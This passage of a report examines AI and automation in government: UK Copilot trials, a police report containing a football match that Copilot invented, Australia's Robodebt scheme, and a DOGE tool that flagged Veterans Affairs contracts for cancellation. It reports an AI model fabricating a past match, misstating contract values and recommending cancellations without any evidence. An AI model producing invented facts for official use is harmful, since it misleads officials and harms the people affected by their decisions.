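| 12 organisations (Government Digital Service) | Users' own estimates, no comparison group | 26 |
| Benefits department (Department for Work and Pensions) | Users compared with non-users, after adjustment | 19 |
| HMRC (Collab365 Spaces) | Random allocation, adjusted for uneven use and survey bias | about 12 |

All three estimates rely on what staff reported, and tax officials may have less use for Copilot than staff elsewhere. But the order of the estimates is what one would expect if enthusiasts are more likely to volunteer, answer surveys and overestimate their savings. Saving an hour a week may still be worth the price of a licence, but it is less than half the best-known figure.

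This is little evidence about the backlogs described in earlier sections, because the benefits department gave licences only to central office staff, and nobody in a Jobcentre took part. Faster drafting can help someone who writes policy papers without getting any claimant an earlier decision.

### From trials to half a million licences

Public bodies have meanwhile made much larger purchases. Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*, reports that the health service decided on the rollout after a trial with 30,000 people, where the reported saving was 43 minutes a day. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft rolls out Copilot AI tools*, 200,000 people are to receive it within six months and the rest within a year.

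If all 505,000 people saved 43 minutes each working day, the NHS would gain about 362,000 hours a day. At HMRC's 12 minutes, it would gain 101,000. The difference equals the work of roughly 35,000 full-time staff, so a hospital that cut administrative posts because it expected to save 43 minutes per person could be badly short of staff. NHS work differs from tax work, and the true saving could be higher than HMRC's, but measuring it with the first 200,000 licences would be better than assuming a figure for all of them.

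HMRC has planned more cautiously. *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reports that in October 2025 HMRC announced 32,000 Copilot licences, rising to 50,000 in 2026, after a pilot that projected savings of two million hours a year. Across 50,000 people, that is 40 hours each a year, or a little under an hour a week. Staff had to complete a 90-minute course before receiving a licence.

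By April 2026 HMRC was rolling out 29,000 licences and preparing to switch on Copilot agents (Horton, 2026, *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*). The 2024 trial offers little guidance on agents because Microsoft introduced them partway through and the Government Digital Service left them out of its analysis. Participants who experimented with them found that the agents had trouble identifying which documents in a folder an answer came from, which an official would need to know to check the answer.

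Evaluations tend to be published after the product has changed. The business department tested another AI tool, Redbox, between December 2024 and March 2025, but published its evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), a year and a half later, on 28 September 2026. By then the department had become the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also found, in its March 2025 report on AI in government, that old IT systems and poor data were holding departments back, and that departments had no systematic way to share what they had learned from pilots. Old systems limit tools like Copilot, which can't summarise a case file in a database they aren't connected to. Copilot can also open whatever its user can open, so if an office has been careless with permissions, a routine question may bring up a file that the official should not have been able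 to see.

### Sorting the replies to a consultation

The government has also built its own tools. Consult, developed by its in-house AI unit, reads free-text answers to public consultations and proposes a list of themes. Officials can correct the list, and Consult then assigns each answer to one or more themes. In 2025 the government tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures and compared its sorting with that of human coders. It reported that the most common themes were much the same in both.

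Such a test is easier to interpret than a survey about saved time, because the people and the tool do the same work. A common measure of their agreement is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (answers both assigned to the theme) / (answers the tool assigned + answers the people assigned)

Suppose the tool assigns 100 answers to the theme "cost", the human coders assign 90, and 76 answers are on both lists. The score is 2 × 76 / (100 + 90), or 0.8, where 1 would mean identical lists. Some of the missing 0.2 reflects normal disagreement, since two people who sort the same answers also differ. Researchers therefore need a second group of human coders to know what score to expect.

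Like the sentiment analysis of planning comments, Consult can miss a rare but important reply and still score highly. If it files five warnings out of 2,000 replies under "other concerns", the overall agreement hardly changes. To catch them, an official would have to read every reply in that category, and perhaps a random sample of the rest.

### The football match that never took place

In the Copilot trials, the main harm from a false statement was the time somebody spent correcting it. But a false statement in a police report became part of the case for barring a group of people from a football ground.

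Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. In October the city's Safety Advisory Group, through which the council, the police and other services assess the risks of large events, decided that Maccabi supporters should not attend. It relied heavily on West Midlands Police, which had classed the match as high risk. The intelligence the force gave the group cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, a London club, that never took place.

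When MPs on the Home Affairs Committee asked about this, the chief constable said the force had not used AI. In January 2026 he wrote to the committee to correct himself, explaining that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot. He said that until a few days earlier he had believed somebody had found it through a Google search.

Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, had by then reviewed the force's evidence for the home secretary. He mainly criticised the police for confirmation bias, because they had looked for material that supported a ban instead of testing whether they needed one. They had overstated the threat posed by Maccabi supporters and understated the threat to them. Their account of the violence around Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam also contained claims that did not match what the Dutch authorities said. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament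 that she no longer had confidence in the chief constable, and he retired that week.

Copilot contributed a single false item to the report, a West Ham match that did not exist. Anyone could have caught it in a minute or two by looking up West Ham's past fixtures, but nobody did so before the report reached the advisory group, whose members had little reason to suspect the error. The ban might well have gone ahead without the false match, because the case rested much more on Amsterdam, and people had made the errors about Amsterdam.

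But the two kinds of failure probably reinforced each other. An officer looking for signs of trouble is less likely to question a result that supplies one. Once the invented match was in an official document, it looked just like the verified items. If each item had had a note of its source beside it, a colleague could have traced the match at once. The chief constable would also have avoided giving Parliament a wrong answer, since he evidently could not find out from the force's own records how the match had got there.

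A ban on Copilot would have prevented this mistake but not the slanted report. A rule that officials must check AI output might not have prevented it either, if people further along did not know that any of the text came from AI. For example, some interviewees in the business department checked output less carefully when it was only for their own use. Private notes like these often end up in shared documents, and the check that was skipped at first is never done.

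### Why an office cannot easily tell whether a tool works

A department that wants better evidence than a staff survey might turn to benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a scoring method that researchers use to compare AI systems. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, searched more than 1,300 papers for benchmarks of AI agents that would be informative for a public body. Drawing on research in public administration, they looked for the following:

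- The tasks form a process, in which later steps depend on earlier ones.
- The tasks and data are realistic.
- The work is specific to the public sector, or subject to the same legal demands.
- The results include what the system costs to run.
- The results include a measure of fairness, such as whether it works equally well for different groups.

No benchmark met all of these criteria. Only eight both tested a process and concerned the public sector, in areas such as court administration, climate finance, logistics and security. About a fifth of the papers reported costs, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one paper reported both.

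The first requirement matters because small error rates add up. Suppose an agent handles a benefit claim in five steps: it reads the letter, finds the file, identifies the rule, calculates the payment and drafts the decision. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets the whole claim right only 77% of the time (0.95 to the power of 5). A benchmark that tests the steps separately would give a score of 95%. An average can also hide unfairness, since an agent could do well overall and still regularly misread letters from people who write English as a second language.

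Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model to label the papers and checked its labels against 54 papers they had labelled by hand. They argue that their conclusion is safe because the model generally labelled papers as meeting their criteria more often than they did. This holds for whether a benchmark tests a process and whether it is realistic, but not for whether it is relevant to the public sector. The model labelled 15.2% of the hand-checked papers as relevant, compared with 23.5% for the researchers, so the review may have missed some suitable benchmarks. This is unlikely to change the main finding, because a missed benchmark would also have had to report both cost and fairness, which almost none did.

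Even a perfect benchmark would test only the AI system. It could measure how often a model invents football matches, but not whether an officer in Birmingham would check that a match took place. That depends on the office, which can find out only by observing its own staff using the tool, and by continuing to do so as the staff and the tool change.

Public bodies are not set up to oversee AI agents continuously, according to *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025), which draws on interviews with six German officials from federal, state and municipal agencies. In these agencies, separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility review a project when it starts or changes in a way that concerns them, and can veto it. After approval, the agencies generally do not treat oversight as a continuing task. Some project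 teams also drop features in advance to avoid conflict with the compliance units.

Six people, all recruited through an AI course that one of the researchers coordinated, cannot represent German administration, let alone British. But the weakness they describe is easy to recognise in the Copilot trials. Approvals that depend on someone reporting a change work poorly when the supplier makes the changes. A data protection officer who approved Copilot in September 2024 approved a product without agents. Copilot had agents by December, and some departments told the Government Digital Service that they were struggling to keep up with the supplier's changes.

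Agents act much more often than a compliance unit can meet, which makes one-off approval even harder. Schmitz and colleagues therefore want to move most oversight to the departments that use the agents, where people know what a correct decision looks like. A central unit would keep some control, partly because staff who work with an agent all day may start to adopt its judgments. The officials they interviewed said their colleagues were already overworked and saw supervising unreliable digital tools as another burden. If Copilot saves these colleagues 12 minutes a day but continuous oversight takes longer than that, the office will have less time for its cases than before it bought the tool.

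## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the checks that failed

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used automated data-matching to reclaim welfare payments from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. Under the scheme, known as Robodebt, a computer's calculation became a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. Robodebt used fixed rules and simple arithmetic rather than modern AI, but it is the best-documented case of a government automating decisions faster than it could correct them. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, summarised its findings in an overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

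### Twenty thousand letters a week

Australians on income support had to declare their earnings each fortnight, and the law based their benefit for that fortnight on those earnings. Employers separately reported pay to the tax office, often as one total for the year. The department had compared the two sets of figures for years. A mismatch could mean hidden earnings or have an innocent cause, so officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files each year. They contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details.

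In its 2015 budget, the government planned to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. At the old pace, officers would have needed 43 years to examine them. The government expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per mismatch. The Royal Commission found that the reasoning behind such estimates was weak, because a mismatch does not prove a debt and officers had probably already found most of the money in the files they had examined.

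The savings depended on handling nearly every case online, without staff. The department ran a pilot and a manual version of the scheme in 2015 but did not properly evaluate either before the full launch in September 2016. It then went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, so each week it challenged as many people as it had previously investigated in a year. It had put off testing the online screens with users until 2017.

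### How averaging produced false debts

The calculation at the centre of the scheme, called income averaging, worked as follows:

1. The department obtained from the tax office the pay that a person's employers had reported.
2. It compared this with the earnings the person had declared and, if they differed, told the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided the pay evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
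4. For each fortnight in which the person had received a benefit, it worked out what the benefit would have been on the averaged pay, and treated any excess as a debt.

The department could also add a 10% penalty. It recovered the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the next 13. While she is out of work, she correctly draws a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight:

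reduction = 0.5 × (earnings − 100)

Her pay for the year is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. Earnings of A$500 reduce the benefit by A$200, so each benefit payment looks A$200 too high.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Averaged earnings | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$300 | A$300 |
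| Apparent overpayment | None | A$200 |

The system raises a debt of 13 × A$200, or A$2,600, and a penalty would bring it to A$2,860. The woman has declared everything she had to. The tax office has A$13,000 on record and she declared zero only because she earned the money while she was off benefits, when she did not have to declare it.

The averaged figures do not support the debt when applied to the whole year. Someone who actually earned A$500 every fortnight and claimed throughout would have been due A$7,800, A$1,300 more than she received. But the department looked for overpayments only in the fortnights when it had paid her.

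Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits do not. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, noted on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy that the method was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, the department had to establish that a debt existed. The legal magazine LSJ explains that the scheme in effect shifted this burden of proof to the people receiving benefits. They had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business, and others were unhelpful.

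Many people never learned that they had to prove anything. The department wrote to former recipients at addresses it had held for years, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people contacted the department. Others logged on and confirmed the employer's annual figure because it was correct, with no warning that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

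Asking for help was also difficult. The designers left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online, and told staff to send callers back to the website. The notices did not explain how debts were calculated. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2023) points out that people therefore could not tell whether a debt was wrong, and found it very hard to challenge. Difficult procedures normally keep people from making requests of a government, but here they kept people from contesting the government's demands, and everyone who gave up was left with the debt.

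Mothers told the inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

The department did not save the labour it had expected to, either. The online system failed so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

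### The legal advice that Cabinet did not see

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with a law based on actual fortnightly earnings. In February 2015, the Department of Human Services told ministers about advice that the plan would need new legislation. But by 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no legislation was required. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved it on 25 March.

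The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading officials at Social Services while they prepared the Cabinet submission. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including the former minister Scott Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It referred no one for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

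The Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, examined the scheme after newspapers reported obviously wrong debts. Social Services first gave him new in-house legal advice, which said that averaging was acceptable as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning and falsely said that the department had since changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017, he reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report against critics, so his investigation ended up protecting the scheme.

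The law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services in August 2018 that the law did not permit this kind of averaging. Social Services left the advice as a draft and did not act on it.

### Rulings that changed one debt at a time

People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews federal decisions. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal for almost 40 years, repeatedly ruled that the debts had no legal basis, according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023). He found that averaging was not strong enough evidence of a debt, and that recipients did not have to produce payslips to avoid one. He said the department usually appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy, but it never appealed a ruling against Robodebt.

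An appeal would have made the dispute public, because the tribunal published decisions at its second level but not at its first. By accepting each defeat, the department could recalculate that person's debt and continue averaging everyone else's income. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that this "shielded" Social Services from adverse publicity. Some officials did not know what the tribunal had decided. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a significant 2017 ruling.

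When a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department tried the same approach, recalculating the debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. But government lawyers suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, about averaging. He advised in September that averaged pay could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, nearly three years after the scheme's errors became national news.

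All these checks depended on officials' cooperation. Cabinet relied on their description of the proposal, the Ombudsman on the documents and explanations they gave him, and the tribunal on their willingness to apply a ruling to other cases. The scheme ended only after the department faced a court that could make a binding public declaration about the method itself.

### Refunds and settlements

In 2020 the government dropped all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion, according to the Royal Commission. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, but the department could not tell which ones from its calculations.

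The government also settled a class action, which paid group members about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that had not been available when the court approved this deal, and the claimants' lawyers appealed. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the Federal Court approved the agreement, worth A$548.5 million including costs, on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment from the A$475 million would be A$3,800.

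SBS News puts the scheme's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, but this appears to include the debts written off. The refunds and the two settlements come to about A$1.4 billion in cash. The refunds only returned money already collected, so the government lost about A$660 million on the averaged debts, plus the cost of running the scheme. The budget package containing Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

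### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Cabinet proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. It also recommended a legal duty for departments to help the Ombudsman. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process and on responses to the Ombudsman. If the rule on legal advice had existed in 2015, Cabinet should have seen the warning about averaging.

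The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* advises all agencies subject to tribunal review to learn from the tribunal's rulings. But this is only guidance, and the department had already ignored a legal duty to have due regard to relevant decisions.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells departments that a system needs express authority in legislation to make an administrative decision under it. Senate committees also check whether a bill would automate decisions that call for discretion (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2026). These rules force a government to defend automation in public, but they do not stop parliament from authorising a bad system.

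Australia still does not have the general law on automated decision-making that the Royal Commission proposed. The law would give people a clear way to seek review and a plain explanation of how the system works, and it would let independent experts inspect the system's business rules. A separate body would audit automated decisions. The government promised to consider the law and the audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, and held a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 it assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

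Agencies have kept automating in the meantime. Since November 2025, the health department has required the use of a tool that classifies how much support older people receive, based on data that human assessors collect. The assessors could not override the tool, and it classified many people whose health had worsened for less support than before. The department had received 834 requests for internal review by the time a Senate inquiry examined the tool. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors override it, but the lower house had not passed the bill by July 2026. A government bill on disability support would allow computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion.

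People often cannot find out whether a computer made a decision about them. Australia's national information regulator, the OAIC, reviewed the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. Only four disclosed that they did so, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. None had published a policy on using automation. Privacy law now also contains a transparency obligation for automated decisions, and the regulator sought views on it in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026).

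Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to create the missing framework. It would require agencies to tell people when they had used automation and give humans the power to override the result. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

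### How far the lessons apply to AI

The error in Robodebt began before the scheme was automated. In the manual version of 2015, staff relied on the tax office's figures when people did not reply, and automation let the department repeat this error 20,000 times a week.

The central problem was missing information, and a more capable system would not have solved it. A yearly total of A$13,000 could come from earning A$500 every fortnight or A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year. A language model might guess the pattern from the person's occupation and be right more often than averaging, but its guess would not be evidence of a debt. If the department had wanted the missing information, AI could have reduced the burden on people by reading payslips in any format or asking them in plain language when they had worked.

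Robodebt's errors were unusually easy to diagnose. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission as calling the system "extremely rigid", because it followed its coded rules until someone changed them. A lawyer could state the faulty rule in a sentence, and one court declaration could invalidate it for everyone. The government could later identify the people affected by searching for debts calculated with income averaging.

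Systems that learn from data behave less predictably and can pick up biases from it, as AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) explains. If a language model decided benefit claims, two people with the same earnings might receive different answers, and a successful appeal by one would reveal little about the other's claim. A government might have to decide every case again to compensate everyone affected.

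Regular checks on random samples therefore matter even more with AI, though they would also have exposed Robodebt. If only one in ten of the debts calculated by averaging income was wrong, an officer who checked 50 random ones against payslips would have had a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9^50). Appeals are a poor substitute because only people who realise something is wrong and feel able to contest it will make one.

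Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, reads the Royal Commission's main message as "There should have been a human in the loop". He is right about the individual debts, which officers no longer examined. But many people outside that loop noticed the flaw, and neither the in-house lawyers nor the tribunal members could stop the scheme. A caseworker who reviews AI decisions would be in the same position if she could correct single cases but not get the system suspended.

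AI may also help people contest a faulty scheme sooner. In 2016, few recipients could work out where their debt had come from. A chatbot could now compare a recipient's payslips with the debt notice, explain the averaging and draft an appeal within minutes, so a similar scheme would probably face far more challenges in its first months. But language models have already greatly increased many tribunals' work, according to Boughey's *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If a tribunal takes a year to decide the first appeal, a system that sends 20,000 letters a week will have sent more than a million by then.

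## Staff cuts and AI adoption in the US federal government

In 2025, the US federal government lost staff and expanded its use of AI at the same time. That January, President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), initially led by Elon Musk, to cut spending. The Department of Transportation has since lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, according to federal data cited by the investigative news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica (2025) also reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans, aimed to cut around 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 jobs. Over the same period, the White House told agencies to adopt AI faster.

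### What agencies report using

Federal agencies have had to publish lists of their AI uses since Trump's first term. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses, up from 710 two years earlier, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Most of them are in large agencies:

| Agency size | Agencies reporting in 2025 | Average uses per agency, 2024 | Average uses per agency, 2025 |
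|---|---|---|---|
| More than 15,000 employees | 13 | 114 | 211 |
| 1,000 to 14,999 employees | 17 | 32 | 48 |
| Under 1,000 employees | 11 | 4 | 5 |

The totals are rough because each agency decides what counts as an AI use. Some listed statistical programming languages such as R, and some listed the same tool several times for different offices. Clearer reporting instructions probably account for part of the growth. The lists also leave out the Defense Department, some intelligence agencies and anything DOGE did with AI. Of the uses whose status agencies reported, nearly 60% were still pilots or at an earlier stage.

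The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, sets the rules for these uses in memoranda. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Brookings reports that the budget office's new memoranda kept much of Biden's system, including chief AI officers and the lists of uses. The new memoranda changed which uses count as risky. Under Biden, agencies had to flag AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. Agencies now have to flag a use as "high-impact" only if it is the "principal basis" for an outcome.

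The new wording can exclude important tools. Suppose a system ranks 500 tips about possible attacks and an FBI agent reads the top 50. The ranking largely determines what happens to the 450 tips that nobody reads, but the bureau could say it is not the principal basis for any decision because the agent decides what to do about each of the 50. Of the about 200 previously flagged uses that Brookings could trace from one year's list to the next, agencies had downgraded 32, including a tool for triaging threats at FBI field offices. Agencies also interpreted the definition differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement treated a use as not high-impact when its output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection marked similar uses as high-impact.

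For each high-impact use of AI, an agency must give information about testing, impact assessments, monitoring and ways to appeal. Agencies left out some of this information for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation in 2025. An agency may have tested a system without reporting it, but the public cannot tell which agencies did.

### Hiring, purchasing and budgets

Agencies had few AI specialists even before the cuts. Of more than 56,000 technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016, just under 3% explicitly mentioned AI, according to Brookings. The Biden administration tried to change this and advertised 318 such jobs in 2024. From the start of 2025 to April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that required AI expertise.

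The cuts may also have removed many recent recruits. New federal employees serve a probationary period, as long as three years in some agencies, during which managers can dismiss them more easily. At least a quarter of the AI jobs had been advertised since the start of 2024, so many of the people in them were probably still on probation. Nobody has published how many left. At an event in July 2025, a speaker named Berkowitz described "more of an exodus, to put it mildly, than an inflow" (Newhouse, 2025).

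Agencies without their own specialists depend on suppliers. Contractors helped develop 72% of the fully operational AI uses whose origins are known, but only about half of those still in preparation. Brookings suggests that agencies may recently have become better at building their own tools, or that they may be able to build a prototype but not run it at scale. The staff losses make the second explanation more worrying, because agencies also need their own experts to judge what contractors deliver.

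Agencies also start preparing a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so their spending at the end of that year is based on a forecast about 30 months old. Security approvals are based on an assessment of a system at a single point in time, and a major change can trigger a new assessment. Asking the public what they think of a tool can require approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which takes six to nine months. A central modernisation fund offers more flexible money, but agencies are usually expected to repay it, and the fund's authorisation recently lapsed for two months.

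These delays affected one of DOGE's engineers. *Sahil Lavingia's DOGE diary* quotes him as saying that security rules kept him from installing basic programming tools on his government laptop, and that he began to see why the VA outsourced so much of its software.

### A tool for cancelling contracts

Lavingia, who had founded an e-commerce company and had no experience in health care or government, started at the VA on 17 March 2025. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The VA says it had 76,000, so its staff would have had to review more than 2,500 a day. Lavingia wrote the first version of an AI tool for the job on his second day, with AI helping him to write the code. It worked in three steps:

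1. The tool gave an OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of a contract, about 2,500 words, and asked it to extract details such as the supplier, the purpose and the total value.
2. It gave the model the same 10,000 characters again and asked whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel.
3. Lavingia put the munchable contracts at the top of a list and passed it to VA employees.

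The opening pages of a contract often contain little about the work. OpenAI sold models that could process more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older one that the VA already had under contract. Slow procurement and a very short deadline together made the tool worse. A department with a current model, or with six months for the review, could have avoided this fault.

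The instructions were also vague and sometimes contradictory. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces them. They spared "direct patient care" and "necessary consultants", but condemned consulting services, anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" and any work that the VA's own employees could easily do. Lavingia did not tell the model which contracts the law required or how a hospital depends on its suppliers. Some results went against his own exceptions:

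| Contract | Relevant instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet service for VA offices | Spare IT infrastructure that directly supports patient care | Munchable, because it was several layers removed from care |
| Maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients | Spare the maintenance of critical medical equipment | Munchable, although the model had marked every detail of the contract "not found" |
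| Audits and compliance reviews | Spare them | Many munchable, as "soft services" |

The second result is the most serious, because the model had found no information about the contract. The tool treated a lack of evidence that a service helped patients as a reason to cancel the contract. A more careful design would have included a third category for contracts that someone needed to look up.

The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of about $37 billion, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct amounts were available in a public database, so Lavingia did not need a language model to find them.

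He revised the instructions after earlier mistakes, but ProPublica found that every correction dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, rather than ones it had wrongly flagged. Such one-sided corrections make the tool flag more contracts, whether or not it becomes more accurate.

### Who reviewed the list

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia said that nobody cancelled any without human review and that VA staff later corrected the wrong values. He said he "would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". The VA described several rounds of review by its contracting experts and senior staff. Fierce Healthcare's *VA terminates 585 'non-mission-critical or duplicative' contracts* quotes the department as saying career experts could stop a cancellation they thought would harm veterans.

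Some staff described a much weaker check. One recalled having only a few hours to justify a contract, and an internal email limited each justification to 255 characters. Others could not tell who made the final decision. The email and the short deadlines predate Lavingia's arrival, so they show how the VA reviewed contracts a few weeks earlier, but not how staff reviewed his list.

The tool's effect on cancellations is also uncertain. According to a letter from two members of the Senate Committee on Veterans’ Affairs (2025), officials began cancelling more than 870 contracts in February and paused some after the list leaked, and the VA announced on 3 March that it would cancel 585. Lavingia had not yet started work, so his tool cannot have selected those. ProPublica later found at least two dozen contracts on his list that the VA had cancelled, including maintenance of a gene-sequencing device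 used in cancer research, but the VA might have cancelled some of them without his tool.

A proper review of the flagged contracts would have been feasible. If an expert needed an hour to read each one and call the hospital involved, 2,000 contracts would take 2,000 hours, or about a month's work for 12 people. With that review in place, it would have been reasonable to use AI to choose which of the 76,000 contracts the experts read first. The letter asked the VA's inspector general to determine how much career experts took part in the decisions and whether there were any plans to replace the cancelled services.

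### Grants cancelled with ChatGPT

A court was able to examine the records in a similar case at the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, museums and documentaries. Two DOGE employees pasted descriptions of hundreds of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. In April 2025, the endowment cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon (2026) called this the largest mass termination of grants in the endowment's history.

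Ascher (2026) reports in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because the museum wanted to offer an "inclusive" experience, and a documentary about the Colfax massacre because the massacre affected Black civil rights. The government argued that these answers only gave context for its decisions. Judge McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers as its reasons. She ruled that the classifications "are the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

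She found that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. On 7 May 2026, she permanently barred the government from giving them any effect, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia reports. By then, the researchers and museums had waited 13 months.

A better chatbot might have spared the whaling museum, but it would not have made the cancellations lawful, because officials were using it to select grants by viewpoint. Using AI made the case easier to prove, because ChatGPT had stored the question and produced a written reason for each grant. Officials rarely write down that they are cancelling funding because a project concerns Black history. An agency that kept no such records would be harder to challenge.

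### Writing regulations with Gemini

The Department of Transportation plans to use AI to draft regulations, such as those on aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. In December 2025, it showed more than 100 employees how its version of Google's Gemini could do this. Attendees told ProPublica that the presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed in keywords, and received something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a rule it wants to make. One employee recalled that the draft seemed to lack the text of the rule itself.

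The presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and that staff would do the rest, including catching invented information. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said the department wanted rules that were "good enough" and did not need them to be perfect or even very good.

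Writing regulations faster is valuable because a complex one can take years, and in that time people may be hurt in accidents that a new safety rule would have prevented. The delay also keeps an outdated rule in force, with costs for companies and their customers. A department that has lost more than 100 lawyers has another reason to want help with drafting.

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs most federal rulemaking, normally requires an agency to publish its proposed rule, let the public comment, and explain the basis of the final rule. Courts also expect the agency to answer significant comments. They can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important problem or gave reasons that do not fit the evidence.

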